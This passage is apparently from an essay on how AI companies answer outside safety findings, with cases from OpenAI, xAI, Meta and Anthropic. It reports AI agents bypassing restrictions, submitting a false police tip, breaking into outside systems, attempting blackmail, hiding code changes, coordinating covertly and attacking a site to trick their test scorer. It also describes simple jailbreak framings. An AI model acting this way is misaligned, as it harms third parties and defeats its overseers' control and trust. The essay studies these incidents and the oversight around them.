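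In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and collected 20 harmful responses. It reported each one through OpenAI's web form for users in the European Union. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes one reply from the company in two weeks. The reply did not identify the report it was answering or address the harmful content.

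This is better evidence than an anecdote, but it is still limited. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI might have treated them as a single complaint. It might also have acted on them without telling the user, but a child who reports dangerous advice and gets no reply cannot know whether it did.

### When an exclusion is honest triage

A company that receives many reports has to sort them, and some will be trivial, duplicated or wrong. Excluding a whole category can be a reasonable way to save time for the people who fix problems. A bounty's scope also usually determines only what the company will pay for, and it may read reports that fall outside that scope. An "out of scope" reply may therefore be a defensive tactic or a reasonable way to manage the workload.

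Published rules help to separate the two, particularly if the company wrote them before it received the report. For example, researchers can hold OpenAI to the rules of the public bug bounty it opened in March 2026 for safety problems that do not qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The programme lists what it accepts and excludes jailbreaks, but will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

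Clear rules can still be bad ones. For attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. The invented coding assistant leaked a private file in 30 of 200 trials, or 15%, so it would miss that threshold and the team would have to hope for the case-by-case exception. There is a case for requiring a fault to be repeatable, since engineers need to see it to fix it. But at a 15% failure rate, engineers who ran 20 independent trials would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one leak. An attacker who can plant the same text on thousands of web pages does not need to succeed half the time.

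Another sign of honest triage is a working route for findings that the main channel excludes. OpenAI runs a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions. This makes it hard to argue that the company excludes jailbreaks from its public programme because it does not want to know about them. However, the private programme covers only biological safety, so a researcher whose jailbreak produces advice on self-harm cannot use it.

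Who has to resubmit a redirected report also matters. OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass submissions between themselves, so the researcher need not start again. The providers that told Fire and colleagues to report elsewhere left the resubmitting to them, much as hospital staff did with the patients they redirected.

Response times are the third thing to look at, and companies have begun to promise them. Piao and colleagues found response commitments in 65% of policies that mention AI and in 31% of the others. A company can easily keep such a promise with an automatic thank-you, so the useful figure would be the time until it accepts the report, rejects it with a reason or repairs the flaw. OpenAI replied to one of CCDH's 20 reports, but by this stricter measure it answered none. If companies published these times and the number of reports they receive, outsiders could also judge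 whether the queue was the problem.

### A reply that left out the finding

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had already tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 for *Fake Friend* (2025), and that time OpenAI did respond. Researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States. One persona was depressed and suicidal, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers prepared 20 prompts for each persona and spent up to two hours on each conversation, sometimes following ChatGPT's own suggestions. When ChatGPT refused, they could usually get an answer by saying that the request was for a friend or a presentation.

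Two of the three accounts received harmful advice within two minutes of registration. Later in the conversations, ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for the first persona and a dangerously restrictive diet for the second. The researchers found that signing up required no effective proof of age and no evidence of a parent's consent.

They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) to be harmful, and 297 of those offered some kind of follow-up.

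The 53% figure comes from the API, not from the teenagers' accounts, so it does not measure what a 13-year-old would see in the ChatGPT app. The prompts were deliberately about dangerous subjects, so it also does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A campaign group's own staff decided which answers were harmful, and they counted some that came with warnings. The conversations from the teenagers' accounts are stronger evidence, because they took place in the real product and the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them.

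OpenAI could have raised any of these points. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that the company instead said it was still refining how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations". It said that some conversations "may start out benign or exploratory" before turning to sensitive topics, and that it was working on better ways to detect distress. O'Brien and Ortutay wrote that the company did not directly address the findings or ChatGPT's effect on teenagers.

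The statement, at least as the Associated Press quoted it, clearly fits what the hospital coders called evading. It does not mention the accounts' registered age, the missing parental consent or the ease of getting round a refusal. It describes only one way things go wrong, a harmless conversation that drifts, which fits badly with harmful advice in the first two minutes. OpenAI had an excuse for brevity, because it responded after viewing the report on a Tuesday and CCDH published on the Wednesday, which left little time to check 1,200 responses. But it could quickly have said whether it treats a 13-year-old's account differently from an adult's.

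OpenAI's next reply was more specific. Futurism reported that in October CCDH found harmful content in 63 of 120 responses from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect improvements it had made early that month. Whether or not that is a good answer, another tester can check it.

Meanwhile OpenAI had begun to act on what its August statement left out. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), posted on 2 September, it promised parental controls within a month. It released them on 29 September. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI concedes in the same post that people can get round the safeguards if they try. In January 2026 it added age prediction. According to *Our approach to age prediction*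 (2026), the company estimates from account details and behaviour whether a user is under 18, and applies extra protections if so.

Later tests suggest that these measures have only partly worked. In October 2026 Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covered more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI launched a dedicated mode for teenagers. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert arrived. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in November CCDH, which it calls the Center for Countering Digital Harm, found 41% of responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks. The fall from 53% in 2025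 may not be an improvement, since the earlier figure came from the API and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

CCDH should not get credit for the parental controls. OpenAI's announcements do not mention the group, and they list Common Sense Media, another nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware among those who helped shape the controls. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) notes that the controls also followed a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. His parents say ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods before his death.

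OpenAI also says that it began building the controls earlier in 2025. If so, it was probably already working on one of the problems CCDH described when it issued its August reply, which did not mention that problem. Companies have ordinary reasons not to announce unfinished products, and a press officer may not have been free to mention the controls. The reply shows that OpenAI evaded the finding in public, but it is weak evidence of what the company was doing about it.

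## Delegitimising: replies that attack the source or the method

Delegitimising is the second layer of Gillespie's model. A company may dismiss the critic as a type of person, question the critic's motives or funding, or declare the finding too flawed or incomplete to answer. OpenAI's statement about *Fake Friend* was evasive, but it did not attack the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). If the company had dismissed CCDH as a campaign group, the label would have been accurate, but it would not have refuted the finding that ChatGPT wrote suicide notes.

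A reply that attacks the source or the method can be fair, since some critics have money at stake and some studies are bad. But it is hard to judge how much the criticism, if true, should change anyone's view of the finding.

### "Legacy Media Lies"

When Reuters asked Elon Musk's AI company xAI about its chatbot Grok generating sexualised images of children, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." The commentary newsletter The Present Age describes the exchange in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

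This is stereotyping, because it assigns Reuters to a group that part of the audience already distrusts. News organisations do sometimes publish false stories, but this reply gives no reason to think that Grok did not produce the images. Software sent it before anyone at xAI could have considered the question, and any reporter would have received the same three words, whatever they asked and whether or not their story was true. A coder could equally well classify the reply as avoiding, since an automatic message means the company does not have to deal with the question.

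The label "legacy media" also does not fit the workers and the nonprofit that had already raised concerns. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that 12 current and former xAI workers had regularly come across sexually explicit material involving child abuse while working on Grok. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, told the outlet that xAI had filed no reports of such material in 2024, when the centre received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. xAI may have found nothing to report or may not have looked, and a spokesperson could have said which.

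Gillespie expects a vigilant audience to push speakers towards subtler tactics, and hospital staff replying in public never stereotyped patients. xAI's automatic reply is blunt, but it may have been meant for a different audience. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Musk once posted a screenshot in which Grok called the technology news site The Information garbage, "like most legacy media", and praised Musk's own platform, X. People who enjoyed that post would be unlikely to object to the automatic reply. Somebody may also have set up the message as a joke that nobody later changed.

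A company that shows contempt for one kind of critic may still respond to others. After state election officials sent a letter of complaint, Grok's developers added a link at the top of its answers to election questions.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In Gillespie's model, distrusting means questioning a critic's motives. Companies usually do this in a sentence or two, but OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. Krietzberg reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025) that in early August 2025 the company served two on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, one for Encode and one for him personally. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, counts at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas. The demands covered donor information and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

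OpenAI said it had subpoenaed Encode to gather evidence for its defence against a lawsuit in which Musk challenged its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon added that OpenAI was not suing Encode, and that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

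The suspicion had some basis. Musk owned a rival AI company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his case. OpenAI's quarrel with Musk was also serious. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) describes a letter, sent weeks before the trial, in which Kwon asked two state attorneys general to investigate Musk's conduct.

Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. According to Particle News, six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh, which had filed the brief, denied any contact with Musk. Encode, The Midas Project (an AI company watchdog) and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from Musk.

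One of the demands is particularly hard to connect with Musk's lawsuit. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked Encode for all its documents and communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had lobbied for. The demand for communications mentioning Musk would presumably have already covered any messages Encode exchanged with him about the law. The article describes OpenAI as having fought the law publicly, whereas Kwon said the company had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

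Responding to a subpoena also takes time and money. Encode has three employees, and Calvin estimated that free legal help had saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Other groups said insurers had turned them down. Calvin praised OpenAI's safety research in the thread that made the dispute public (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*), but called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

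Whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone does not affect the classification. The company's public suggestion that rivals might be behind its critics is a clear case of distrusting. The subpoenas are harder to classify, because the evidence OpenAI requested might have cleared the nonprofits. Given the brief, it looks reasonable to have asked Encode about its contacts with Musk, but not about SB 53. The case for questioning groups with no part in the lawsuit is weak unless OpenAI had a specific reason to suspect them.

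The case is also an imperfect example of a reply to a critical finding, because OpenAI was dealing with groups that opposed its restructuring or wanted more regulation, and it did not present the subpoenas as an answer to any test or audit.

If the documents had shown that Musk paid for everything, OpenAI would have had good reason to tell the public, but the arguments for SB 53 would have been just as strong.

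### When doubt about a source is reasonable

In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, the philosophers Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss a similar case, in which Bob and Wilma are arguing about acid rain. Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem and that fixing it would cost too much, and Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton call this a bias argument, a charge that someone has a commitment or interest that favours the view they are defending. They think Bob has made a valuable contribution, particularly if Wilma had not mentioned the coal company herself.

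Bob's remark means that Wilma has to offer more than her own word, but this has to be a burden she can meet, for instance by citing a recent investigation by an independent agency. Bob goes wrong if he treats her position as settling the matter, because a coal company director can be right about acid rain. The extreme version is poisoning the well, or claiming that someone is so biased that nothing they say can count. *Poisoning the Well* (Walton, 2006) analyses this as a tactic for silencing an opponent who is entitled to take part in the discussion.

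In the invented case of the coding assistant, the company may fairly mention that a competitor funds the university team, and readers then have good reason to look more closely at the 30 failures. The team can respond by releasing its logs or by asking a laboratory without such funding to repeat the trials. If the second laboratory finds a similar failure rate, the competitor's funding is no longer a strong reason to doubt the result.

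Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) gives three questions to ask about an attack on someone's character, which also apply to attacks on someone's funding. One is how good the evidence for the charge is. xAI's automatic reply does badly on this question because it offered no evidence that Reuters had lied. Another is whether the attacker concludes that the claim is false or only that the person's support for it deserves less weight. A person's interest in the outcome can justify giving their support less weight, but it can't by itself show that the claim is false.

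Whether a source's character is relevant depends on how much of the claim rests on the source's word. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* distinguishes doubting a statement backed only by the speaker's word from attacking a person who has given an argument. Many safety reports contain both such statements and arguments. In *Fake Friend*, for example, CCDH's campaigning was relevant to the 53% figure, which rested on its staff's judgement, but much less relevant to the conversations that the Associated Press had reviewed.

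Whether bias is a fault also depends on the critic's role. Walton argues in *One-Sided Arguments* that bias is normal in advocacy and becomes a fault only where people are entitled to expect a balanced exchange. People don't expect a lobbying group like Encode to argue OpenAI's side, but they are entitled to expect balance from an auditor who claims to have measured a failure rate, or from a company that publishes a safety report on its own model.

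### Research that companies fund, and the tobacco comparison

If a critic's interests justify closer checking, so do a company's. In *Smokescreen*, an essay in favour of regulating AI, Hiscott (2025) notes that studies have found strong correlations between industry funding and conclusions that suit the industry. These correlations are a good reason to examine company-funded results carefully, but they do not show that any particular result is wrong. They could arise partly because companies fund studies they already expect to favour them.

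Ignoring everyone with a connection to the industry would also be impractical. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of faculty working on ethics, had at some point received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Disqualifying them all would exclude many of the companies' critics as well as their defenders.

AI executives face the difficulty that Krabbe and Walton identify for Wilma. If she plays down acid rain, Bob can accuse her of bias, but if she calls it a serious problem, he can ask why she helps to run a coal company. Similarly, an executive who says that AI is safe appears to be protecting sales. An executive who warns that it is dangerous invites what Hiscott calls a cynical interpretation, that industry leaders exaggerate the risks so that regulators will depend on them. Either suspicion might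 be correct in a given case. But someone who applies whichever one fits is also poisoning the well, because they will dismiss the executive's view whether it is that AI is safe or that it is dangerous.

Hiscott compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research intended to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Hiscott writes that British American Tobacco was concealing evidence of that harm in the 1960s and 1970s, when S. J. Green headed its research. Green later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

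The tobacco history shows that an industry can use respectable-sounding requests for better evidence to postpone regulation, but not that AI companies are doing so. Green's company hid what it knew, and nobody could have discovered that from its requests for proof, because honest scientists ask for proof too. Hiscott acknowledges that some leaders of AI companies, unlike those of tobacco companies, publicise the risks of their own products. Hiscott also says that AI companies have become much more secretive about their research since 2020. If so, outsiders have grounds for asking to see more of it, but they cannot infer from the secrecy what the research contains.

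Green was writing about when society should act, and it may well be sensible for a government to act before it has proof. Whether a coding assistant leaked files in 15% of trials is a narrower question, and a company is right to ask for the evidence.

### Calling a finding incomplete or flawed

A company can also attack the report rather than the critic. One way to do this is invalidating, which the hospital study also found. Gillespie and Reader distinguish invalidating from attacking the critic, but they consider the outcome the same because nobody can act on the complaint.

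Safety reports do leave out details that engineers need, such as the model version or the exact prompts. Pointing out these omissions does not settle whether the flaw exists, and the company usually knows whom to ask for the details or may have its own records of the test. Sometimes the company caused the gap by refusing to give testers the information it then complains they lack.

A company may go further and say that the method was wrong, as Amazon did when it disputed an outside audit of its facial analysis software. The size of the error then matters. Suppose the coding assistant's maker shows that the file was already public in 10 of the 30 failures. The failure rate falls from 15% to 10%, but it is still false to advertise that the assistant cannot send private files outside the workspace. To defend that claim, the company would have to show that none of the 30 was a real failure.

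A company might object that hidden instructions are rare on real web pages. That could be a strong argument about how often customers will suffer a leak, but it has no bearing on whether an attacker can cause one. If the company only calls the study "flawed", readers have to guess which conclusions the flaw affects.

### A dispute about the rule

In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the law Encode had lobbied for. The law, which had taken effect in January, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and stick to them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan gives both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

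The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the company's first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

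OpenAI had also promised its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date", including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026). These precautions seem mainly designed to stop people from misusing the model, but the allegation was about safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacks. At least as Nolan reports it, the reply did not attack the group. OpenAI did not mention the group's funders or call it anti-technology, although it had subpoenaed the group and its founder, Tyler Johnston, only the year before. The reply is therefore neither stereotyping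 nor distrusting, and because OpenAI gave reasons, it is not denying in Gillespie's sense either.

OpenAI's reply could still be wrong. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous", which makes it harder to insist that The Midas Project's reading was a mistake. Calvin thought the wording "doesn't look ambiguous". An advantage of arguing about the wording is that outsiders can read the framework and judge for themselves. However, OpenAI explained what the wording meant in the safety report it released with the model, and The Midas Project argued that any clarification should have come earlier. When a company first explains a rule in a case where it needs that explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had always understood the rule that way.

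OpenAI's claim about autonomy is harder to check. A spokesperson said the company had relied on "proxy evaluations", meaning indirect tests, and on the judgement of internal experts. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

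Readers have to take the experts' judgement on trust, and the experts' employer wanted to release the model. By Walton's standard, that justifies asking for the details of the tests, but it does not show that the experts were wrong. The Midas Project might well have had a grudge against OpenAI after the subpoenas, but that would make little difference to its reading of the framework, which rests on a public document.

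Violations of SB 53 can lead to fines in the millions of dollars. When Nolan asked, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

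## Limiting: replies that accept a finding and narrow its meaning

A company that limits a finding accepts it and does not argue, as OpenAI did to The Midas Project, that it has kept to its own framework. It may say that the failure is rare, that one employee or an old version caused it, or that engineers have already fixed it. It may also repair the one example in the report and leave similar failures alone. Hospital staff did much the same when they helped one patient without changing the service, and readers rather liked that response.

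Replies that limit a finding are harder to judge than insults because their factual claims are often true. A company that has fixed a fault, for example, should say so in its reply.

### Repairing the example and leaving the class

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to "write a text that will scare my grandmother into sending me her bank PIN", and it does. The tester reports this, and the company adds the sentence to a list of blocked prompts, so the chatbot now refuses it every time. The tester then tries 50 rewordings, and 41 still produce a usable scam, including a request for "an urgent message from a bank to an elderly customer who must confirm her PIN tonight".

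The company can truthfully announce that it has fixed the reported prompt, and a journalist who tries that prompt will confirm it. But the prompt was only evidence of the fault, which was that the chatbot would write scams. To fix the whole class of failures, engineers might train the model on many differently worded requests, or check its drafts for any attempt to obtain a PIN.

A broader fix takes longer and may also stop a bank employee from writing a sample scam for a training course, so it is sensible to block the reported prompt on the first day, particularly if people are already sharing it. The company's reply becomes defensive when it presents the block as a complete fix. Testers can make this harder to do by keeping some of their rewordings private, so that the company can't block those specific sentences.

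### xAI's "unauthorized modification"

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reports dozens of such replies. The replies were public, so outsiders could see the problem before xAI explained it.

The next day xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. According to IT-Online, the company said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies and "core values".

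With this explanation, xAI blamed someone who broke the rules. It may well be true, but it doesn't explain how anyone could rewrite Grok's instructions without being stopped. xAI partly explained this when it conceded that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as TechCentral (2025) reported. To fix this weakness in its procedures, the company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and constant monitoring of Grok's answers. It also said it would publish the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

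xAI did more than blame an individual, but it left out what outsiders would need to judge the repair. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not identify the staff involved or say what had happened to them. Naming a junior employee might have been unfair, but xAI could have said how the person got round the review and how senior they were. Seniority matters because a new check on ordinary engineers would achieve little if an executive could overrule it.

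Publishing the prompts is the remedy outsiders can most easily monitor. The researcher DiResta thought it might be a good step, or it might be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. Even if xAI keeps publishing them, readers have to trust that Grok is using the published prompt, and a prompt does not show changes that engineers make by retraining the model.

### Meta's "erroneous" examples

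In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document about how its chatbots could behave. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the document permitted the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, generate false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine after Reuters asked about it, and removed the passages about children.

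Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company should never have allowed such conversations. Global News quotes him calling the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". In a statement to The Verge, reposted by TechYes, he distinguished the policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" in which teams had grappled with hypothetical scenarios.

Meta conceded a lot by not defending the passages, but Stone's account turns a finding about Meta's rules into one about some mistaken notes. If a policy bans sexualised content about children, and an example beside it marks a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, an employee will reasonably conclude that the ban does not cover romance. Stone did not explain who had added the notes or how long they had been there, which would help show whether they were a stray error or a considered decision. In *Hawley Letter to Meta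 re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), the US senator Josh Hawley treated the notes as rules that Meta had reportedly approved, and complained that the company had retracted them only after they came to light.

Deleting the passages also changed a document, but not necessarily what the chatbots do. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* reports that Stone acknowledged inconsistent enforcement of the company's rules on chatbot answers. If so, a chatbot could have kept breaking even a good rule. To find out whether the chatbots' behavior changed, someone would have to test them from accounts registered to children, before and after the deletion. Stone's quoted remarks also concern only the passages about children, not the false medical information or the racist arguments that were part of the same finding.

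The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta later restricted teenagers to chatbots focused on education and creativity, and cut off their access to characters such as "Step Mom". Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes". These measures came much closer to fixing the whole class of problem. Otway's admission also fits poorly with Stone's insistence that Meta already had clear policies and that only the notes were wrong.

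### Anthropic's "minimal real-world impact"

Reuters exposed Meta's rules, and anyone on X could see Grok's replies. But Anthropic found and reported its own problem, so its disclosure is not a reply to a critical finding from outside. It still shows how a company can describe a fault in limiting language and yet make a broad change.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified "to date" had "minimal real-world impact". It also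 considered them much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide there on 18 July, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model left the name and contact fields blank and claimed to recall "someone matching the description in the area", as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

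"Minimal" is a fair description of the consequences, but the police pointed out that their own safeguards had limited the impact and that this did not make the fabricated tip any less serious. This is a good point, because another police force might not have a spam filter, and a company that measures a fault by the harm it happened to cause takes credit for other people's precautions.

The police also called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). Landymore reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 8 October, although CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notification to 7 October. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip and, by the earlier date,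 nine days to report it. Nine days is slow for a false statement in a murder case, but the ten weeks are more worrying because Anthropic could not have given anyone a reliable count of such incidents during that time.

This complaint is the only outside criticism in the case, and the police could make it only because Anthropic had told them about the tip. Companies that disclose their own faults give critics material that more secretive companies keep to themselves, so a simple count of public complaints would make the more open companies look worse.

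Anthropic's response was considerably broader than the word "minimal" suggests. It could have blocked Claude from one police website, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the suspension covers all of those evaluations and will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic also conceded that its alignment training, which is meant to make Claude behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. It grouped most of the cases under "persistence", its term for Claude's tendency to work around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, and said it was changing its training to make this less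 likely.

The company may have been more worried about what Claude could do next than about what it had already done. It may also have expected a strong government reaction. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how the disclosure prompted the White House to require reports from AI companies.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier, narrower fix, a classifier (an automatic detector) that the company introduced after the July disclosure. It checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access, then blocks the action and alerts a person. The Philadelphia tip came before that disclosure, so it does not show that the classifier failed. But Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be visiting websites, and a classifier for unexpected access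 was not designed to catch a model misusing access it had been given.

The suspension keeps Claude off live websites during Anthropic's internal evaluations, but it doesn't protect customers who use Claude to browse the web. They depend on the change in training, which nobody can judge from the announcement.

### Checking "rare", "old" and "fixed"

A claim that a failure is rare should include its rate and the number of cases examined. Anthropic gave both when it examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality. It found severe potential for this kind of distortion in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. That rate is low, but it amounts to more than 1,100 conversations in the sample, so a reader can accept the figure and still think the problem is serious.

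The denominator of a failure rate should count only the occasions when the failure could have occurred, and the search has to be good enough to find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult this is. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had accessed real outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case among them while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

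The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many similar incidents. But four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is a poor measure of how often Claude breaks into systems. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and in most of the rest Claude probably had no internet connection to misuse. It would be more useful to divide by the number of cybersecurity tests in which Claude was accidentally connected to the internet, which is bound to be far smaller.

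A rate measured in one setting may also be a poor guide to the rate in another. In the same assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later it disclosed that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and Сизов describes the agents in the October cases as looking for material online. Those cases are a reason to ask for a rate measured in ordinary use, although they were milder and so do not refute the earlier judgement.

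If a company says a fault affects only an old version, testers need to run the same test on the current one. The maker of the invented coding assistant says only an older version leaked files. The university team could repeat its 200 trials on both versions. If the old version again leaks files in about 30 trials and the new one in none, the company is right that the new version doesn't have the fault. It should then say how many customers still use the old version, because the fault still affects them.

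"Old" can also refer to the events. The White House said Anthropic had told it that the incidents "occurred in the past" and that the activity had stopped. That is plausible because the evaluations no longer have live internet access, but Claude might still do the same things if Anthropic reconnected it.

To support a claim that a fault is fixed, a company needs to run enough trials on new examples. If the coding assistant's maker runs 200 independent trials after a repair and sees no leak, it can be 95% confident that the true leak rate under those conditions is below about 1.5%. But if all 200 trials use the web page from the original report, the maker learns little about whether other web pages would cause a leak. It would likewise learn little about paraphrases of a blocked prompt by repeating the original wording 200 times.

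Anthropic's research on blackmail illustrates the difference. The Jerusalem Post reports that, in simulated offices in 2025, the company's Claude Opus 4 model attempted blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. It also reports that models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores on the original tests, but that Anthropic does not call the problem solved. That caution seems right, because in later work on Anthropic's alignment science blog, researchers built new scenarios and found related failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

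Haiku 4.5 was also the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. This does not cast doubt on its perfect score for blackmail, which is a different failure, but that score did not measure what the model would do with a form on a police website.

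## Who sets the terms of outside investigations

An evaluator can only find faults in what it gets to examine, and a company that invites an evaluator usually helps decide what that is. Suppose the maker of the invented coding assistant asks the university team to test it again. The company gives the team one day for the tests, requires it to use web pages that the company supplies, and lets it publish only what the company approves. The team finds no leaks because these terms kept it away from the sort of page that caused the 30 failures, so the company has no criticism to avoid, delegitimise or limit.

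Gillespie's layers describe how people resist unwelcome information that already exists. A company's terms of access take effect earlier, because they determine what outside evaluators can find and report. Setting such terms can be a form of avoiding, but the company often does not know what an evaluator would find, and most of the terms have ordinary justifications.

| Term | What it decides | A legitimate reason for company control |
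|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the evaluator answers | A narrow question gets a quicker answer |
| Period | Which events the evaluator studies | The full records may be too large to search |
| Time on site | How closely the evaluator can look | The staff who answer questions are also repairing the fault |
| Models and data | What evidence the evaluator sees | A model may be dangerous to run, and records may contain customers' data |
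| Payment | Who bears the cost | Testing is expensive, and the company can afford it |
| Redaction | Which facts stay secret | Some details would help attackers or competitors |
| Approval of the text | Whether and when the report appears | The company can catch errors and accidental disclosures |
| Future access | Who gets invited next time | The company has to trust people who see its secrets |

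### The questions and the dates

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when about 1,200 of them began using an unauthorised message board to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored their test.

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how training had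 produced the behaviour, or OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairing them.

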